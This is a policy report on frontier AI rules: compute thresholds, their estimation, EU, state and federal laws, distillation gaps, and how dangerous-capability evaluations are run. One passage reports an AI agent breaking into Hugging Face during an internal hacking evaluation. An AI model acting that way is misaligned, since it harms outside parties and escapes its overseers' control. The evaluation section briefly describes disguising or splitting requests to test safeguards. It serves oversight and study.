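# Compute thresholds, mandatory evaluations and pre-deployment approval for frontier AI models, and their effect on developers' investment returns

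## What the rules apply to, and how a frontier model earns money

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models can write text and code, analyse images, answer questions in most fields and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model might do severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack, so these companies have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Members of the US Congress have proposed more duties. Depending on the law or bill, a developer must publish a plan for managing severe risks, let outsiders test its models or audit its conduct, protect its models against theft, report dangerous incidents or, in a few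 proposals, get a government's approval before release. Which companies must comply depends on a threshold, often an amount of computation.

These requirements all cost developers money. Whether they make the next, more capable model a noticeably worse investment depends on when in a model's life each one applies and how the developer earns money from the model.

### From the training run to the paying customer

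A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the numbers. The developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict the next token (a word fragment), compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

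Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip makers use a different measure, FLOP per second, to describe a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A developer that trains a model of one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, with every parameter taking part in every prediction, therefore uses about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶, a one followed by 26 zeros. This would take about 3,200 years on one chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about two months on 20,000 such chips. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according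 to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the leading federal bill uses the same number.

At the end of this run, the model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. The developer then adjusts it further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as a programming problem with a checkable solution, and a score for each attempt guides the next change to its parameters. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because reinforcement learning has become a large source of new ability, the size of the original run no longer fully indicates what the finished model can do. New York's count also includes this later computation.

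For a period after that, sometimes months, only the company uses the model. Staff test it and use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Serious harm can happen at this stage, before the model has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of hacking skills. Two days later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur within structured testing, so it may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) leaves that question open. The EU's AI Act has a similar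 gap because it exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the European Commission's plans, who said that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Developers release, or deploy, a model in one of two ways. Most leading US developers keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can later restrict or withdraw the model. Others publish the parameters ("open weights"). Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, even if ordered to. A government can therefore effectively suspend a released model only if the developer hosts it.

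Running a model for customers also takes computation. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model answers many millions of people, and the total can rival that of the training run. Training compute does not include this computation, but the developer must pay for it, and the cost grows with every sale.

### A sunk cost and a limited time to earn it back

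A developer spends most of the money on a frontier model before the model earns any revenue. It buys or rents chips and pays for electricity, data, researchers and many experimental runs that never become a product. Some of this spending keeps its value, since a data centre can train the next model or serve the current one. The money already spent on computation and salaries is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover by deciding against release.

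A frontier model earns no revenue until it is released. Individuals then pay for subscriptions, businesses sign contracts, and software companies pay per token for access through a programming interface. This revenue first covers the cost of running the model, then the sunk cost of developing it, and the rest is profit.

This income lasts until a better or cheaper model, from a rival or the same company, displaces the old one. A software firm that buys access by the token can often switch suppliers with modest effort, so the developer of the best model in spring may have to cut its price by autumn. The developer rarely loses everything, because some customers stay with a model they have tested their own products on, subscribers tend to move to the same company's successor, and the methods learned in building one model carry over to the next. Internal use earns no fees but may be worth a great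 deal if it helps the company release the successor sooner. Still, the period in which a developer can charge a premium for having the best model is short, and when it ends depends largely on what other developers do.

The order of these events matters more for a regulated AI developer than it would for a steelworks. Any check required before release comes when the developer has spent nearly all it will spend on developing the model and has earned nothing from it. A check that only requires more staff and testing adds to the cost, but one that delays release while rivals keep to their dates also shortens the period in which the model earns money. A suspension after release interrupts that period. Investors deciding whether to fund a more capable model will also compare it with continuing to sell the current one, so a duty that applies to both models changes that comparison less than a duty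 that applies only to the new one.

### From threshold to sanction

The binding regimes differ in many details, but they share four steps. A threshold determines which developers or models are covered. The developers responsible must then produce evidence about the danger and how they are handling it. Somebody judges the evidence, and a developer that has failed faces a sanction.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the US House of Representatives, includes all four. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version selects developers by training compute and then sorts them into tiers by revenue and spending. Developers in the top tier would have to publish and follow a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on release. They would also have to open their records to a private verifier licensed by the Commerce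 Department. The verifier would judge whether their precautions are sufficient. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for a limited time.

In the European Union, a public authority, the Commission's AI Office, judges compliance. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). New York's penalties are much lighter, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $3 million is about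 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. It is a negligible share for the largest developers, whereas the European maximum rises with turnover.

A regime can fail at any of the four steps. The threshold may exclude a small but dangerous model, the tests may miss some of a model's capabilities, and the body judging the results may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Voluntary arrangements lack the fourth step, so a company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment but no fine.

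### Which rules are in force

The European rules are the furthest along. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, a year after the duties began to apply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the two companies questions and was assessing the replies. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but the delay does not directly affect these enforcement powers.

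In the United States, the binding laws are state laws. California's SB 53 already applies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, at about the same time as Illinois's SB 315. The three laws overlap, but California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York allows 72 hours, and Illinois also requires an outside audit.

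The federal executive branch has so far relied on requests and promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that centres on internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

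Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Its work began with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which its two authors later split into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The most restrictive of the main bills comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

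Legal status in early December 2026:

| Instrument | What it is | Status | Since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU law; extra duties for the most advanced models | In force | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | State law on safety frameworks and incident reports | In force | January 2026 | The Paypers |
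| New York RAISE Act | State law on safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 27 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, similar, with independent audits | Enacted, not yet in effect | Effective at the start of 2027 | The Paypers |
| Executive order | Presidential request for early access to models | Issued | 2 June 2026 | FedScoop |
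| White House accord | Promise by six companies | Signed, voluntary | September 2026 | AP |
| Great American AI Act | Broad federal draft, since split into 11 bills | Proposed | 4 June 2026 | Saxena |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill on frameworks, verifiers and emergency orders | Proposed, under revision | 23 July 2026 | Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Federal bill on shutdown powers | Proposed, in committee | 23 July 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
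| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal bill for a ban and a pause | Proposed in both chambers | September 2026 | Crowell & Moring |

The federal rows are the most likely to change. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will set the agenda but cannot legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, and in early December it saw no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. But his administration's position has shifted before. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked change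 among senior officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026.

Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the changes include wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The change that matters most to developers' costs is in how the bill treats state laws. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, leaving companies with one national rulebook in those areas. Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, the federal rules would instead be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. She had not released the full text by the end of November,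 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the floor stays in the bill, a developer would have to meet the federal standard and any stricter state standard.

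## Thresholds: which models and companies are covered

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a model's developer has additional duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁶ in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act. No meter records how many operations are used to train a model, so somebody has to estimate the total.

### Estimating training compute

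One method estimates training compute from the model's architecture, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It counts only active parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

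The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach (utilisation), and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation would perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation is easy to forget. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, but this assumes top speed throughout. At 40 percent utilisation, the figure would be 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

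The European Commission's guidelines accept both methods, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Developers have all the inputs for either method, but many do not publish them, so outsiders often have none. In those cases Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this approach on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to place most models, but not all, above or below a threshold. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it may fall on either side of the American threshold.

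The laws also differ in which computation they count. The EU counts the computation used for pre-training (the large first run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification", but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher count under the EU's rules than under the FRONTIER Act.

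### The case for counting computation

The argument for compute thresholds dates from 2023 and 2024, when President Biden's executive order (since revoked) and the EU's AI Act first used them. Heim and Koessler made it at length, as did Pistillo and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Both papers treat the threshold as a first filter for which models should require reporting and testing, with the precautions the developer must take then depending on the test results.

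They argue that computation has several advantages over other measures for that purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can't test a model until it exists. Computation is also hard to hide, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and a cloud company that rents them out can check how much they were used. It also tracks ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows, in patterns called scaling laws. Practical skills improve too, though less predictably. Because computation costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

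Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if the law had no filter and judged every model by its actual dangers, somebody would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds rarely say who would pay for these tests.

Early measurement still works for pre-training, which a developer plans months ahead, but it works less well for total training compute, because the developer may decide how much reinforcement learning to add only after seeing the first results. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training could cross the American threshold a few weeks before release, or its developer could stop just short of it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by covering any company that has "initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, but the company still has to know that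 the model will exceed it.

A single large training run is still hard to conceal, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would take a considerable risk by lying to the government about it. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data are harder for outsiders to check, because much of that work consists of having a model produce answers, which looks like serving customers.

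### Where computation and ability come apart

The link with ability has weakened the most, for several reasons that are worth keeping separate.

A fixed compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of danger, because better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, three years bring four doublings, and a developer can match an older model with a sixteenth of its training compute. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, below even the European threshold. This rate is an average for general performance, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

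In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. Reinforcement learning has made this advice outdated, because it can improve a model substantially with relatively little extra compute. A 2025 analysis that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems step by step. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50 percent on difficult competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering.

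The EU and the FRONTIER Act both include this later training in their totals, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by moving computation from one stage to the other. But a simple sum counts every operation equally. If an operation used for reasoning training adds more ability than one used for pre-training, two models with the same total can differ widely in ability. Epoch found that the computation used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. This could not go on for long, since once reasoning training uses a tenth as much computation as pre-training, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal. But it suggests that the ratio in today's models is very different from the one legislators had in mind in 2023.

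A model's ability also depends on what happens after training. Letting it reason for longer, search the web or run its own code can improve its performance without changing its parameters, and none of this counts towards a training threshold. The resources for it are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in general had grown 2.6 times. A legislator could try to count this computation as well, but customers decide how much of it to use after a model is released, so it could hardly determine which models need testing beforehand.

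In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In an early demonstration, the student DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. According to Epoch, most rules count the student's training compute and ignore the teacher's, although much of what the student can do comes from the teacher. Distillation is the clearest exception to Heim and Koessler's argument that cutting compute is a poor way to evade a threshold because it also produces a weaker and less dangerous model.

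Epoch expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models with the largest training budgets, so it does not conclude that legislators should abandon compute thresholds. Its expectation seems right, and a threshold is still a reasonable way to find the first model with a new dangerous skill. But it is a bad way to find later models with the same skill, and these can follow quickly. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

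### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, so a law also has to define when they become responsible for the result. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it does not know the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the new provider's documentation duties then cover only its own changes, unless the model is in the most advanced class, in which case it must meet all the duties for that class. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the rule never applies to the original developer, whose further training, before or after release, counts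 as part of the same model.

The one-third limit is generous. The model in the hardware example above took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could add almost 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. That is about twice the amount that puts an entire model in the EU's strictest class. Training under the limit can also change a model a great deal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised one of its models' scores on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the original pre-training compute. An outside company that had done the same would have stayed under the limit.

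The FRONTIER Act has a different problem because its compute total includes both the original run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a start-up that briefly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP has produced a model above the threshold. Whether the start-up has also "trained" a frontier model, as the definition of a frontier developer requires, is debatable. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer because it counted a modified model as new if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

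### How many models each line captures

As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers cross any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds will cover by 2028. They assumed that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4 times) and the historical trend in training (6.3 times). They weighted the forecast three times as heavily as the trend. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

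Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, the models in each tenfold size range together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that this pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share of each year's training compute vary, mostly between 5 and 50 percent, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

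| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast has some support. The method's ranges for 2020 to 2023 included every actual count, although this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from those years. Newer chip supply figures are also consistent with the forecast. The 3.4-fold forecast assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

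Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that may be, so the true figure at that point was probably between 33 and 55. That range fits a forecast of 45 for the end of the year. Above 10²⁶, the list gives figures for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the second figure is speculative. It has no estimate for several others, including OpenAI's o3. Only forecasts are available for today's number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming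 test* that tens of models were likely to cross the European threshold within months.

Neither forecast is a count of regulated models, because some of the models included are available only in China, and some generate video and may not qualify as general-purpose. Some companies will also become providers by modifying existing models. The EU could settle the number for its own market, since the EU AI Act's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the strictest class.

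Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would capture a stable 14 to 16 models a year in the median forecast, with a range of 6 to 35. That stability might suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing how much computation its rivals had used, which they keep secret. The threshold would also release models from oversight because somebody had built a larger one, even if they could still help a terrorist as much as before.

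### Spending and revenue

Most American rules combine a compute threshold with a financial one. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue, the same thresholds as New York's law. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the one below.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model; report incidents |
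| FRONTIER Act, large developer | As above, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | As above, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research and development | Safety framework, risk reports, independent evaluation |

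The proposal in the last row comes from the policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June. Anthropic has an interest in where the threshold is set, because it would be covered under either scheme and the exact threshold mainly determines which of its smaller rivals would share the duties.

The leading companies are far above all of these amounts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of this paid for serving customers, which the FRONTIER Act does not count as development, but the company's development spending would still reach $10 billion in far less than three years.

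Which companies are covered depends more on the wording of these definitions than on the amounts. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires revenue *and* spending. It would have to report incidents but would need no safety framework or audit, even if it were running a very dangerous model internally. Anthropic's proposal would cover it because it requires revenue *or* spending. The FRONTIER Act also counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, whereas Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI. An AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would therefore meet the bill's revenue test even if it sold nothing itself.

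The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million worth of computation. If an hour on a chip like those in the hardware example costs $2, this buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A dollar threshold does not require agreement on how to count operations. The amount of computation it corresponds to also rises without any decision by a regulator, since the same sum buys more every year. This keeps the number of covered companies down, but it lets increasingly capable models fall below the threshold.

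### Regulating the company

A law could go further and define coverage by company instead of by model. A company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would have to manage its risks properly in everything it does. Epoch mentions regulating organisations as a way to avoid disputes about which operations count.

A company-based rule is attractive because many of the dangers arise from how a company behaves, such as poor security, careless internal use of agents and failure to act on warnings, rather than from a particular training run. Such a rule would also apply before a new model crosses any threshold, and would cover the small models that a large developer releases alongside its flagship. It would not help against a dangerous model from a small company, and regulators would still need a model-level criterion to decide which of a large company's many models need thorough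 testing. The American laws and bills already combine the two approaches, using computation to identify models and financial criteria to identify companies.

### Tested capability

The most direct solution is to regulate models that can do dangerous things, which EU law already does on paper. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the strictest class if it has "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

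Heim and Koessler agree that tested capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but they see practical problems with using it as the threshold. A developer would have to test its model to find out whether it was required to test. The results would also come only after the model exists, and perhaps after its public release. They would depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law has little reason to try hard. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute to determine which models must be tested, and the test results to determine what happens next. Anthropic's proposal similarly starts with a compute threshold and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the cost of training a dangerous model falls.

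### A cheap copy of a frontier model

A distilled model shows how differently these rules work. Suppose a company trains a frontier model with 500 billion active parameters, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone then uses it to generate one trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. A smaller "student" model with 30 billion active parameters trains on these answers and nine trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at $2 per chip-hour the chips would cost about $4 million. Suppose also that the student inherits most of the larger model's hacking ability.

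The student model is below every compute threshold, including the European one, even though the EU counts the compute used to generate the synthetic data. It would exceed the thresholds only if the law also counted the compute used to train the teacher model. That rule would classify almost every small model trained on a frontier model's text as a frontier model, and most of these are harmless.

It now matters who made the student:

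| Rule | The frontier developer made it | A small outside company made it |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU designation by capability | Covered if the Commission designates it | Covered if the Commission designates it |
| FRONTIER Act | Company covered, but the student is not a frontier model | Neither covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Risk reports include it if the company offers it to customers | Not covered |
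| Company-based rule | Covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to have a safety framework that applies to each of its frontier models, which the bill defines by computation alone. Even a developer with the strictest duties in the country could therefore release a student model trained below the compute threshold without applying its framework to it. This may be an oversight, and a few words would correct it. Anthropic's proposal avoids the gap by requiring risk reports that summarise the dangerous capabilities of every model a developer offers to customers.

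Only a capability rule works for the outside company, and only if somebody tests the student model before the company publishes the model's parameters. Designation after publication can impose duties on the company but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Acting on the teacher is more promising. An outsider can copy a closed model only by sending it an enormous number of requests, which its developer may notice. Anthropic proposes channels for developers to report such "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. Testing the teacher also gives early warning of what its students may soon be able to do. None of this helps if the teacher is an open-weight model, since anyone can run it privately.

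### Moving the line

Everyone involved accepts that the thresholds will need updating, but they disagree about the direction. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also bring in more and smaller developers, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models just above it are harmless. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 25 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 and 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. A regulator that wanted to keep the number of covered models constant would therefore have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. If algorithms improve at the rate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each operation also becomes about six times as productive over those two years. A model just below the new threshold would then be as capable as one that needed about 60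 times the old threshold two years earlier.

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns of the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision and a procedure for rebutting the presumption. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change.

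Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a review only every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. More importantly, the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds. It would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds. If dangerous models became common at 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

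## Mandatory evaluations: what is tested, by whom, and how often the answer is wrong

Once a model is above a threshold, somebody has to find out how dangerous it is. The words for this in laws and bills are "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit", and they cover four different activities.

A test of dangerous capability measures the most a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a company's network. Testers prefer a version without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about a model's ability. A test of safeguards uses the version customers will get and measures how hard it is to obtain dangerous help from it. Testers disguise their requests, split them into harmless-looking parts, and check whether the developer's monitoring detects them. A developer needs both results, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be acceptable to release.

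In a review of the developer's risk assessment, the reviewer reads the developer's evidence, asks questions, and judges whether the conclusion follows, and may not run any new experiments. A compliance audit checks only whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. A company with a weak framework and a dangerous model can pass by following the framework. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on similar grounds, because its annual auditors would check the company against its own framework but would not check whether the company's public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

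### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help criminals hack. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and how. For example, a criminal with basic programming skills might use the AI model to enter a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records. A foreign intelligence service would need much less help with such an attack, so a test designed around the criminal is a poor measure of how much the AI model would help the intelligence service.

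The testers cannot attack a real hospital, so for each task they build a simulated network with known weaknesses and hide a file in it for the model to retrieve. They divide the attack into stages to see how far the model gets before it fails. They also keep the tasks secret, since a model trained on the solutions would appear more skilled than it is.

The testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They give it hacking tools, more time to reason and better instructions, and they may fine-tune it to stop it from refusing requests. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

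The number of attempts also matters. If the model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. The higher number is more relevant if the criminal can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure would alert the hospital.

A success rate means little without a comparison with people. The testers could time professional hackers on the same network, or run an uplift study, which compares novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 40 with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points, so the model might be a minor convenience or a serious danger.

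Somebody must now judge whether the result crosses the limit in the developer's safety framework, for instance "substantial help to a novice". That judgment has to account for how the test differed from a real attack. The model looks more dangerous than it should because the simulated network had no security staff watching it, but less dangerous because the testers had two weeks and criminals will have years.

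From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

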